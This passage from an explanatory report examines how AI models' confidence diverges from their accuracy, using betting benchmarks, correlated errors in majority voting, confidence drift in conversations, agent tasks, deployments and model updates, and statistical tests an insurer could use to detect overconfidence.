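It is zero when b equals t and positive otherwise. It is also the extra loss a model would suffer on average in pretraining for giving a probability of b when the true frequency is t. With a stake of 2b − 1, a win multiplies the money by 2b and a loss by 2(1 − b), so the growth rate becomes

t ln(2b) + (1 − t) ln(2(1 − b)) = D(t‖50%) − D(t‖b)

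*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, in which the probabilities implied by the market's odds replace the 50%. The bettor's money grows only if their beliefs are closer to the truth than the odds are. For the bettor who believes 65%, D is 0.0050 for the odds and 0.0212 for the bettor's beliefs, and the difference is the loss of 1.62% per bet. For small gaps, D grows roughly with the square of the gap, as does the loss from wrong decisions when confidence is spread out.

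However, overconfidence raises the bettor's average wealth, which grows by 3% per bet with a 30% stake and by 1% with a 10% stake. A few extremely lucky bettors pull up that average, while the typical one loses most of their money. A company with one pot of money should care more about the typical result.

Bettors usually protect themselves by staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount because, as *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains, the gain from Kelly betting falls quickly if they have overestimated their edge. If the bettor who believes 65% halves the stake to 15%, growth rises from −1.62% to +0.37% per bet. For a bettor whose belief is accurate, halving the stake reduces growth by only about a quarter.

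The insurer would be in this position if it approved larger payments at higher confidence and those payments were a substantial share of its capital. If it pays small claims out of large reserves, its losses simply add up.

Grady and colleagues tested whether models could bet profitably on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Every model lost money on average over five runs, and only 3 of the 25 runs ended in profit. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average loss of 8%. These losses aren't clean evidence of overconfidence, because the bookmakers' margin was about 5.3% and the models had to place at least one bet, however small, on every matchday.

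Newer models also lost money in a test on 324 Japanese horse races, where the racing association keeps about 20% of the money bet. *JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found negative average returns for all 29 models, including GPT-6 Astra (−3.2%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (−21.2%). The test used Kelly stakes but capped each at 1% of the bettor's money, so compounding can explain little of the losses.

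All nine models overestimated how often the horses they bet on under the Kelly rule would win, even though seven of them underestimated how often their top picks would win across all races. One model gave the horses it bet on an average 16.78% chance of winning, but they won 5.21% of the time. It also lost money with equal stakes, so the sizes of its bets weren't the cause.

This happens because the rule bets only when the model's estimate of a horse's chances is higher than the market's. The market's final odds were more accurate than any model's forecasts, so these higher estimates were often mistakes. The models made their forecasts without access to the odds, which made such mistakes more likely.

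An approval threshold has the same effect. Suppose every claim is 92% likely to be valid, and the assistant randomly marks half of them 89% and the other half 95%. Its average confidence is right, but if the insurer's threshold falls between those two figures, the insurer automatically approves only the claims the assistant overrated.

### When the gap stops adding up

Overconfidence on some decisions can cancel underconfidence on others, but only in some of these cases. On the assistant's original 1,000 claims, the errors in its two confidence bands cancel, and the insurer gets the 150 mistakes it expected. In a chain, a step that is more reliable than expected can also offset one that is less reliable. The errors don't cancel at a threshold, because sending good claims to staff unnecessarily doesn't make up for the bad ones the assistant approved. They don't cancel with Kelly stakes either.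 If the true chance of winning is 55%, a bettor who believes it is 60% half the time and 50% the other half is right on average, but their money doesn't grow.

Feedback limits the damage because the extra bad approvals build up only until someone corrects the gap. If the insurer checks outcomes and adjusts its threshold after 1,000 approvals, it makes 30 extra bad approvals instead of 30,000. The horse-racing test shows that models can sometimes correct the gap themselves. Xie and colleagues let agents revise the prediction programs they had written after each day's results, and compared these agents with copies that kept the original program. Revision significantly improved seven of the 29 models by reducing overconfidence, but three got worse because they overreacted to biased early samples or a few noisy results. Racing also provides clear results every day, whereas an insurer may never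 learn that a claim it paid was invalid.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because people review their work before it takes effect, while an unattended customer-service agent has no such protection. But human review may be weakest when a model is overconfident, which is when it is most needed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research suggesting that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right answers that sound hesitant.

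Confidence may also have no effect on decisions. If the insurer approves every claim, it makes the same number of bad approvals whether the assistant states 92% or 95%. The same is true if a bad approval costs as much as a good one gains, because the insurer should then approve any claim the assistant rates above 50%. The insurer could still misjudge how much money to set aside because of the gap, but the bad approvals come from the assistant's errors, which an ordinary accuracy test can measure.

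### Why more copies may not help

Asking several times and taking the majority answer can reduce mistakes. If three independent checkers are each right 92% of the time, the majority is wrong only 1.8% of the time, but copies of the same model are far from independent.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept or reject factual claims, maths solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They treated each vote as a comparison of a hidden score with a cutoff, and estimated how strongly these scores were correlated across votes. When they sampled the same model repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84, and taking the majority of three samples gained almost nothing.

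*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), a study of AI systems that vote on people's behalf, found the same thing. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. For the group of voters it represented worst, five runs were no better than one because Claude repeated the same mistakes.

One way to express the problem is to convert N correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

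effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of ways to improve majority voting on competition maths, eight attempts with an error correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.6 independent ones. Giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy didn't solve this problem. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. The formula behind these figures describes only how much the vote share varies. *Odds Law* also shows that if all the voters tend to get a particular kind of case wrong, adding more voters won't help with those cases.

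Using different models helps more, but only up to a point. Li and Hai found average correlations of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. If every model is right with probability p and every pair has correlation ρ, the error rate of even an infinitely large majority vote can't fall below

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For models that are each right 92% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, this is 3.5%. Three independent checkers would do better than an unlimited number of these models. Li and Hai reduced the cost of mistakes by about 16% by changing the number of votes needed for approval, and most of that came simply from considering which mistakes were more expensive.

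Models also often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though this comparison is slightly unfair to voting because the majority included weaker models.

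*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but this is less impressive than it looks. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so even unrelated forecasts can have correlated errors. If half the events happen, and two forecasters choose probabilities independently at random with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86.

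Shared errors can also affect people who deal with many companies. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Not all of that difference is error, because perfectly accurate employers would also reject many of the same people. But if several insurers use similar models, a customer who gets a wrong decision on a valid claim from one insurer may get the same result from others.

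Agreement between copies can also create overconfidence. Suppose valid and invalid claims are equally common, and three checkers that are each right 92% of the time all classify a claim as valid. If their errors are independent, the probability that the claim is valid is 99.9% (odds of 11.5³ to 1). If the three are copies that always make the same mistakes, the probability is still 92%. An insurer that treated the copies as independent would be overconfident by almost eight points, more than twice the gap it started with.

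## Whether confidence drifts after deployment

A confidence gap costs the insurer about the same every month unless it widens, in which case the monthly cost grows. Suppose the claims assistant approves 10,000 claims a month on its own. With a steady three-point gap, it would make 7,200 more bad approvals over two years than its stated confidence implied. If the gap started at three points and widened by a quarter of a point each month, the excess would be 14,100.

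The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can widen because confidence rises or accuracy falls. Researchers have looked for both changes within conversations, during agents' tasks, over years of hospital use and between versions of a model.

### Within a conversation

A model's earlier answers are part of the input for its next one, so repeating a claim might raise the model's confidence in it. Harshavardhan predicted this rise before testing for it in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model answered a question and then four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail, that added no evidence or disagreement. As a control, each model also answered the original question five times in separate conversations.

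| Model | Change in confidence, first to fifth answer | Change on open-ended questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.2 points | −9.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.7 | +2.6 |

Claude's overall confidence fell, contrary to the prediction, and the other two models' overall changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Claude's result is also weak, because with three models tested, at least one would have a p-value of 0.029 or lower about 8% of the time even if none of them drifted. Each overall average comes from only 15 questions (five factual, five technical and five open-ended). The experiment also had little chance of detecting a rise on the factual and technical questions, because confidence on those started at about 98% to 100%.

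The source of the confidence figures is also unclear. Harshavardhan attributes them to a follow-up prompt that appeared only once in each conversation, which isn't enough to compare the first answer with the fifth.

Harshavardhan reports that calibration also worsened, with GPT-5.2's expected calibration error (ECE) rising from 35.5% on the first answer to 62.9% on the fifth, but it was only 5.9% on the fourth. In the control, Gemini's ECE fell from 32.7% to 0.5% between the first and second attempts, even though these were separate conversations and it couldn't have learned from the first. A model that was nearly certain of every answer would have an ECE of about a third if the grader marked only the five open-ended answers wrong, and close to zero if the grader marked every answer right. The swings therefore probably reflect the difficulty of grading questions that have no single correct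 answer.

Pressure from a user has a clearer effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama 3.1 8B trivia questions and then urged it to change its mind with a message chosen at random from a set of persuasive ones. They measured its calibration with ECE@T, the ordinary ECE calculated only from the answers given at turn T of each conversation.

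On the TriviaQA question set, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 6.4% at the first turn to 26.4% at the second. Pooling the answers from all turns gives an ECE of only 9.4%, because gaps between confidence and accuracy can cancel when they run in opposite directions, so a single figure for whole conversations would have hidden most of the increase. The increases on two other question sets were 14 and 11 points. These figures use token probabilities, but the ECE of the model's stated confidence also rose on TriviaQA, from 22.0% to 41.7%.

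Falling accuracy was at least part of the cause, since far more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Accuracy tests with a second turn would detect that, but single-turn benchmarks would not. Confidence also sometimes rose when it should have fallen, as in the 23.7% of conversations with rising confidence where the answer changed from right to wrong.

An insurer would face this problem if claimants could argue with its assistant. The effect may be larger or smaller in current models, because Zhang and colleagues tested three small ones from 2024. It also varied among those three. Gemma 2 9B's calibration worsened less than Llama's, with its expected calibration error on TriviaQA rising from 10.2% to 15.5%.

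Someone with access to the model's internals could also repair the damage. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to estimate confidence from Llama's internal state, using conversations in which they knew which answers were right. At the second turn on TriviaQA, the network's ECE was 2.3%. The language model was unchanged, so it was still just as easy to talk out of a right answer, but the new confidence estimates reflected that.

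A model's confidence can rise even when nobody argues with it and it learns nothing new. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models guess a city from a series of clues. At some points they replaced the next clue with an empty exchange, such as asking whether this was a valid hint and answering yes. Like Kadavath and colleagues, they measured confidence as the probability of "true" when the model judged its own guess. For Llama 3.1 8B, this probability rose from 73.6% to 85.4% after the empty exchange, slightly more than after a real clue. For Qwen2.5 72B, it rose from 52.0% to 66.6%.

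This comes close to showing that overconfidence builds up, because the empty exchange added no information that would justify higher confidence. But the same measure hardly changed for Llama 3.1 70B and fell by about four points for Qwen2.5 7B. In a game of twenty questions, it fell by an average of 3.9 points across the four models. When the models stated their confidence in the city game, it changed by no more than about three points in either direction. Long conversations are therefore less of a risk for an insurer whose software reads stated confidence than for one whose software reads the probability of "true".

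This kind of drift normally ends with the conversation. If the assistant handles each claim in a new conversation, any confidence it gains by repeating itself on one claim can't carry over to the next. That confidence could carry over if the assistant kept one conversation open for months, or saved its earlier verdicts and reread them.

### Within an agent's task

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, which gives its confidence more time to change. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Jean Kaddour and colleagues had an agent attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. These tasks are hard, requiring changes to about 107 lines of code across four files on average. Before, during and after each attempt, separate agents running the same model estimated the chance that the code would work. They could read files but couldn't run the tests.

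| When the agent estimated success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before work began | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work was finished | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

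All three models were badly overconfident at the start and at the end, but their average confidence fell during the work. Confidence fell on 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, and by the last check Claude was ten points underconfident. So the gap between confidence and success narrowed or reversed as the work went on, whereas under the accumulation claim it should widen over a long run.

Claude's growing doubt didn't help to identify failures. At each check, its average confidence on tasks it would go on to solve was within five points of its average on tasks it would fail. Its confidence fell further on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). An operator who stopped tasks when Claude's confidence dropped sharply would have tended to stop the ones it was going to solve.

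Confidence then jumped at the final review, from 17% to 61% in Claude's case. The reviewer was a separate agent that saw the finished code but not the struggle to produce it. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one example, the agent that looked at the task beforehand gave a 45% chance of success and noted that the exact name of a browser setting might be hard to find. The agent that reviewed the finished code found its logic sound and gave 82%, but the code failed.

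Comparing the models' estimates wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Before work began, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, and those shared predictions were right only 13% of the time.

Telling the reviewer to search for bugs, rather than asking whether the code was correct, lowered average estimates by 12 to 15 points. Among failed tasks, the share with an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. The extra checking raised the cost per review from $0.23 to $0.52. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, so the new prompt may have helped them tell the two apart, though neither difference was statistically significant.

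With the bug-finding prompt, GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount whether the code worked or not. Kaddour and colleagues got a better result by keeping the original prompt and correcting the estimates with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that maps stated confidence to actual results. This cut GPT's ECE from 42% to 1%, compared with 30% for the bug-finding prompt.

The corrected estimates tell the operator very little about which tasks will succeed. Platt scaling, like isotonic regression, can't improve a poor ranking, and GPT's original estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, so an accurate correction has to put most of them near the overall success rate of 35%. The 1% error probably wouldn't carry over exactly to a new set of 100 tasks, because luck alone would typically move the success rate by about five points.

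*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) also found overconfidence in agents running GPT-5.1 on all five sets of tasks tested. Two of its methods differed only in whether the agent could see the confidence it had stated at earlier steps. If high confidence at one step raised confidence at later steps, seeing those statements should have made calibration worse. With confidence averaged over all steps, expected calibration error (ECE) rose when the agent could see them from 17% to 32% on online shopping and from 38% to 44% on simulated household chores, but fell from 36% to 23% on tasks using copies of real websites. With about 100 tasks in each set, these results don't show a consistent feedback effect.

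### Over months and years

No one seems to have published a long-term record of a deployed language model's calibration. The closest may be the rerun of JEV by Li, Krishnan and Padman, which covered only five days. A proper record would follow one model for a year or more and compare its confidence with the outcomes of thousands of real cases. Without one, we can only predict whether overconfidence grows over months of use.

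Hospitals have such records for older kinds of prediction model. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) describes seven models that estimated each patient's risk of sudden kidney damage in hospital. Researchers built them from admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and checked them against admissions over the next nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk as well as before, but all of them overstated the risk. The error grew over time for the regression models and stayed small and stable for the machine learning models, which included neural networks.

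In the thesis *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) linked models' growing overestimates of kidney damage and deaths within 30 days of admission to falling rates of both. Suppose a model correctly estimates a patient's risk at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If better care then halves every patient's odds, this patient's odds become 1 to 18, a risk of 5.3%. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so its AUROC needn't change, but its estimate for this patient is now almost twice the real risk.

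An accuracy score could even improve as kidney damage becomes rarer. If the model never puts anyone's risk above 50%, it in effect predicts that no patient will develop kidney damage, and that prediction is right more often when fewer patients do.

However, the overconfidence that matters to the insurer is a model being too sure of its answers. A model that predicts a 10% risk of kidney damage is 90% confident that the patient will be fine. If the real chance of that is 94.7%, the model is underconfident about the more likely outcome. The kidney study is good evidence that calibration can get worse while discrimination holds steady, but it doesn't show the kind of overconfidence that concerns the insurer.

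The same process can cause overconfidence if the trend goes the other way. Suppose 95% of the claims that the claims assistant marks as 95% likely to be valid are valid, so the odds that one is invalid are 1 to 19. If a wave of fraud doubles those odds and the assistant doesn't adjust its confidence, only 90.5% of the claims will be valid. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then 4.5 points, all of it due to lower accuracy.

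More recent evidence does show predictions that were too extreme. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, with no changes to the models or their thresholds. System A predicted which patients would get worse, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis and D predicted bad outcomes from scans. Kopanitsa measured calibration partly by its slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread out correctly and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

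| System | Slope before use | Slope, first six months | Slope later | AUROC before use | AUROC, first six months | AUROC later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| C | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| D | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The slope relates the logarithm of the predicted odds to the logarithm of the actual odds. A prediction of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which have a logarithm of 2.94. System C's later slope of 0.85 reduces this to 2.50, which is a probability of 92%, matching the insurer's three-point gap. System A's slope of 0.71 would turn a stated 95% into an actual 89%. These figures leave out a separate overall shift towards overstating risk, which Kopanitsa also found. Also, the outcomes were uncommon, so most of the systems' predictions were probably far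 below 95%.

The first drop in slope could partly reflect the move from tidy validation records to the messier data of daily work, rather than drift. That difference would have been there from the first day. The further drop after six months is better evidence of change over time.

AUROC fell by just 0.01 in Systems A and B in the first six months, so someone who tracked only AUROC would have been slow to notice the problem. But it fell further later, and in System D it fell by 0.03 early and 0.07 in total. Calibration therefore gave an earlier warning in some systems, but in most of them other measures also showed the decline by the end of the period.

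The decline was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the kinds of patients. In the two acute-care systems, for example, the model lacked more recent vital signs and laboratory results when it made its prediction. An insurer might see a similar decline if a new online form let customers submit claims without receipts. Some of the apparent error may also come from successful treatment. If a warning leads staff to treat a patient who then recovers, the records will show a high predicted risk and no bad outcome.

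The causes of drift in hospital models should also apply to language models, but language models may drift at a different speed. Hospital models take a fixed list of inputs, and their probabilities depend on how common the outcome was when researchers built them. A language model can read the whole claim and may lower its confidence when a receipt is missing or a storm has made the damage hard to judge. It may not lower it enough, though, as happened on the life-expectancy questions in the study by Michael and colleagues.

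Recalibration could make an insurer more vulnerable to this kind of drift. The insurer might fit a curve that turns the assistant's stated 95% into the observed 92%. That curve reflects how common invalid claims were in the months used to fit it, so, like the hospital models, it will be wrong when the mix of claims changes, even if the assistant behaves as before.

### When the model changes

A language model can change much more abruptly than the conditions around it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that providers update models without changing their names, so a customer may not know about an update. The paper tests for changes in models' dispositions rather than their confidence. In one experiment, a single overall score would have missed a change because only particular traits changed. An insurer that tracked only average confidence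 could similarly miss a change in the 95% band.

Some updates clearly reduce overconfidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared two OpenAI models, released about two years apart, on working out who had written anonymous answers. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy rose from 25% to 63% and mean confidence fell from 86% to 64%, so the gap between them shrank from 60 points to one. The older model never declined to answer, but the newer one declined in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably tell an author's age or gender from a writing sample.

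But this was one narrow task, and not all newer models from other companies did as well. DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy when it judged the answers blind, and its confidence was among the highest in every condition. Better calibration seems to depend on what a developer trains for, so customers can't assume that a newer model is better calibrated.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, reached a similar conclusion with 15 models and 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some of the questions were impossible to answer without inside knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, and Claude was underconfident on every type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, even though it was one of the newest Google models in the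 test. It did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models.

Flash-Lite was weak at mathematics, but low accuracy alone can't explain its Brier score, which depends on both accuracy and calibration. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.25 at worst, when it states 50% every time and is right half the time. So at least 0.117 of Flash-Lite's score comes from miscalibration, equivalent to a gap of 34 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on every question. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, so its poor result may have more to do with its size than with the new version. A customer who chooses the latest low-cost model could still run into the problem.

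Changing a setting can matter too. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at standard reasoning effort and 0.141 at low effort. An insurer that reduced the effort to save money would need to recheck its confidence threshold, even though the model's name and weights were the same.

None of these comparisons isolates the most worrying kind of update, in which accuracy improves while the confidence gap grows. The change from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience comes close, because accuracy and the number of wrong answers both rose. But the test doesn't record how confident a model is, so it can't show whether the newer model became more confident in its answers.

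An update can also change which confidence signal works best. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that grade text, such as summaries of news articles. Earlier researchers had generally advised using token probabilities, because stated confidence was too high and clustered on a few round numbers. Hsiao found that in OpenAI's newer models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, stated confidence worked better than token probabilities on subjective tasks, provided the prompt warned the model about overconfidence and made it argue both sides before deciding.

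On checks of factual accuracy, the new prompt made older models such as GPT-4o significantly less accurate but didn't reduce the accuracy of newer ones. It also cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. An insurer that upgraded its model but kept its old prompt and confidence signal could therefore miss out on better calibration, and an accuracy report wouldn't show it.

Sometimes an upgrade removes the old signal. Google provided token probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic has never provided them for Claude. An insurer that had spent a year comparing Gemini's token probabilities with the outcomes of its claims would have to switch to stated confidence after the upgrade. It couldn't use the old and new figures to tell whether the new model was more overconfident, because they measure different signals.

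## Statistical tests for overconfidence in a stream of decisions

An insurer that upgrades its model, or suspects that its claims have changed, has to compare stated confidence with outcomes to find out whether approvals its assistant makes at 95% confidence are still right 95% of the time. Its staff could review some of these approvals and label each one good or bad. The insurer then needs to know how many labels it takes to distinguish real overconfidence from chance.

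### One test on a fixed sample

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the data may lead it to reject. Here the null hypothesis is that 95% of these approvals are good. By convention, the insurer might accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when the null hypothesis is true, and want an 80% chance of detecting the gap when only 92% are good. That chance is the test's power. The number of labelled approvals it needs is

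n = ((1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.92 × 0.08)) ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 480

The square roots are the standard deviations of a single outcome at 95% and 92% accuracy, and 0.03 is the gap between those accuracies. On a standard bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, counting both sides, and 80% lie below the point 0.84 standard deviations above the mean.

At 95% accuracy, the insurer would expect 24 bad approvals among 480, and the test raises an alarm at 34 or more. At 92% accuracy the average is 38, so most samples trigger the alarm. Detecting a smaller gap takes far more labels, about 1,800 for a gap of 1.5 points.

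This test also raises an alarm when there are too few bad approvals. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) recommends testing only for overconfidence when safety is at stake, because too much caution is less dangerous than too little. Doing so cuts the required sample from about 480 to about 380.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem, since a test with enough data will reject almost any model. In an example from *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (Ebrahim, 2026), several tests on about 35,000 US hospital patients rejected a model of readmission, even though its predicted risks were off by less than one percentage point for nine patients in ten. Valentin's remedy is to build a tolerance into the null hypothesis, typically one to five percentage points. An insurer that accepts 94% accuracy would test whether accuracy is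 below 94%.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The 5% limit on false alarms applies to a single test. An insurer that tested each day's approvals separately would get about 18 false alarms a year from a perfectly calibrated assistant. Testing all the approvals so far is better, because consecutive tests share most of their data, but the chance of a false alarm still grows with each test. In Ebrahim's simulation, testing the accumulating data ten times at the 5% level raised the chance of at least one false alarm to 21%.

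Allowing each of the ten looks only a 0.5% chance of a false alarm brought the overall chance down to 3.0%. But the insurer has to fix the number of looks in advance, and raising an alarm at any one of them takes stronger evidence. To have an 80% chance of finding the three-point gap at a single look, it would need about 780 labelled approvals instead of 480.

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found the same trade-off in simulated 30-day monitoring of machine learning systems. Standard drift detectors raised frequent false alarms. Dividing the error rate among the tests reduced the false alarms but often made the detectors miss real changes. Frequent false alarms can also lead engineers to ignore the alerts or switch them off.

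### A running product of evidence

The insurer can avoid choosing a sample size by keeping a running score that starts at 1. After each bad approval the insurer multiplies the score by 0.08 ÷ 0.05 = 1.6, and after each good one by 0.92 ÷ 0.95 = 0.968. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at 92% accuracy divided by its probability at 95%. If eight of the first 100 approvals are bad, the score is 2.2, and if five are bad, it is 0.5. The insurer raises an alarm when the score reaches 20.

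If the assistant really is right 95% of the time, the average factor is

0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 = 1

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Its average stays at 1 whatever rule the insurer uses to decide when to stop. Suppose the insurer stops as soon as the score reaches 20. If that happened in more than 5% of cases, those cases alone would bring the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. So the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. If the assistant is more than 95% accurate, the average factor is below 1 and false alarms are even rarer. Statisticians call a running measure with this guarantee an e-process.

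Logarithms show how long detection takes. At 92% accuracy, the logarithm of the score rises on average by

0.08 × ln(1.6) + 0.92 × ln(0.968) = 0.0081

per approval. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(92%‖95%), which also set the losses of the overconfident bettors. The alarm level is ln(20) = 3.00, so the alarm takes about 3.00 ÷ 0.0081 = 370 labelled approvals on average. The true figure is slightly higher, because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

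That is close to the 380 approvals the one-sided fixed test needs, so the running score saves few labels at this gap. It would need more than 480 about a quarter of the time. But the insurer can check it every day, and it reacts quickly to bigger problems. If accuracy fell to 88%, as in the storm season, the alarm would go off after about 110 approvals.

A score built to detect 92% accuracy works poorly for smaller gaps. If accuracy is 93.5%, the score would take about 5,500 approvals to detect the gap, and if accuracy is above 93.6%, the score tends to fall. A score built to detect 93.5% would take about 1,400 approvals at that accuracy. An insurer that doesn't know what gap to expect can run several scores and average them, because an average of e-processes is also an e-process. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) recommends such mixtures and sketches how to monitor a deployed classifier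 whose stated probability differs from case to case.

The guarantee requires each approval to have at least a 95% chance of being good, given everything that has happened before it. Long-run accuracy of 95% isn't enough. If the assistant misreads a clause and makes thirty bad approvals in a week, the score can pass 20 even though the yearly average is fine. An insurer might well want that alarm, but it wouldn't be evidence of a steady gap.

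The guarantee can also fail when outcomes arrive late. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that a simple product isn't valid for forecasts more than one step ahead. A forecaster can't account for outcomes that aren't known yet, so one surprise can count against several forecasts at once. The insurer has this problem if the assistant's errors are related and the assistant approves hundreds of claims before anyone learns that the first was bad. Statisticians can repair the test, for example by using a stricter stopping rule.

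Valentin tried a running product of this form on a simulated robot that estimated its own position. The null hypothesis was that the robot's 90% ranges contained its true position at least 90% of the time. The robot drifted slightly as it moved, and its software didn't allow for that, so its ranges could be too narrow. Valentin ran 500 steps, 20 times at each of three strengths of drift:

| Drift | Runs with an alarm | Median step of the alarm |
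|---|---|---|
| Half the usual | 0 of 20 | – |
| Usual | 3 of 20 | 330 |
| Double | 9 of 20 | 143 |

Valentin presents this as the behaviour a safety case needs, since alarms came sooner and more often as the drift grew. But even at double the drift, the monitor raised no alarm in 11 of 20 runs. This was partly because it checked a random direction at each step, which diluted an error that lay mostly in one direction.

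### Keeping good months from hiding bad ones

A long period of good calibration makes the running product slower to detect later overconfidence. While the assistant is right 95% of the time, the product tends to shrink, and after 1,000 approvals it is typically around 0.001. If accuracy then falls to 92%, the product has to recover from that low value, so the alarm takes about 1,240 approvals instead of 370.

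The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which factories have used for quality control since the 1950s, solves this by never letting the evidence fall below its starting point. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, adapted it to calibration. Their null hypothesis is that the stated probabilities are correct. After each outcome, the chart updates

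S = max(0, previous S + W)

where W is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio like the insurer's 1.6 or 0.968. The alternative in that ratio adjusts the stated odds in one of two ways. It can multiply them by a constant δ, or multiply their logarithm by a constant γ. With γ = ½, a stated 95% becomes 81%. The insurer's gap is milder, at about γ = 0.83.

The limit that S must exceed comes from simulation. At each step, a computer draws outcomes as if the stated probabilities were correct and sets the limit so that a false alarm has a small fixed chance, such as 0.5%. In tests at that setting, a calibrated model ran for an average of 205 to 234 steps before a false alarm. When Franck and colleagues halved or doubled the odds or the log odds, the alarm came after 14 to 43 steps.

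These errors are much larger than the insurer's, and the false-alarm rate would be unworkable at its scale. With 10,000 labelled approvals a month, checked one at a time, a 0.5% rate would produce about 50 false alarms a month. If the insurer resets the evidence, it loses the guarantee of at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so it has to choose a rate it can tolerate.

Franck and colleagues used a much stricter limit of one in 100,000 per step when they tested the chart on images. They trained a classifier to tell vehicles from animals without showing it any birds or planes, and corrected its confidence on 2,500 images. The chart raised no alarm during the next 3,500 images. Birds and planes then began to make up half the stream, and the chart raised an alarm at the 33rd image after that change.

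The chart also detects overconfidence present from the start. Before the correction, the classifier's confidence was far too extreme, and the evidence rose from the beginning. But each chart tests for an error in only one direction. When the birds and planes arrived, the charts for γ = ½ and δ = 2 detected the problem, but those for γ = 2 and δ = ½ did not. Someone monitoring for overconfidence has to choose the right direction or run several charts.

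### Testing the whole range of confidence

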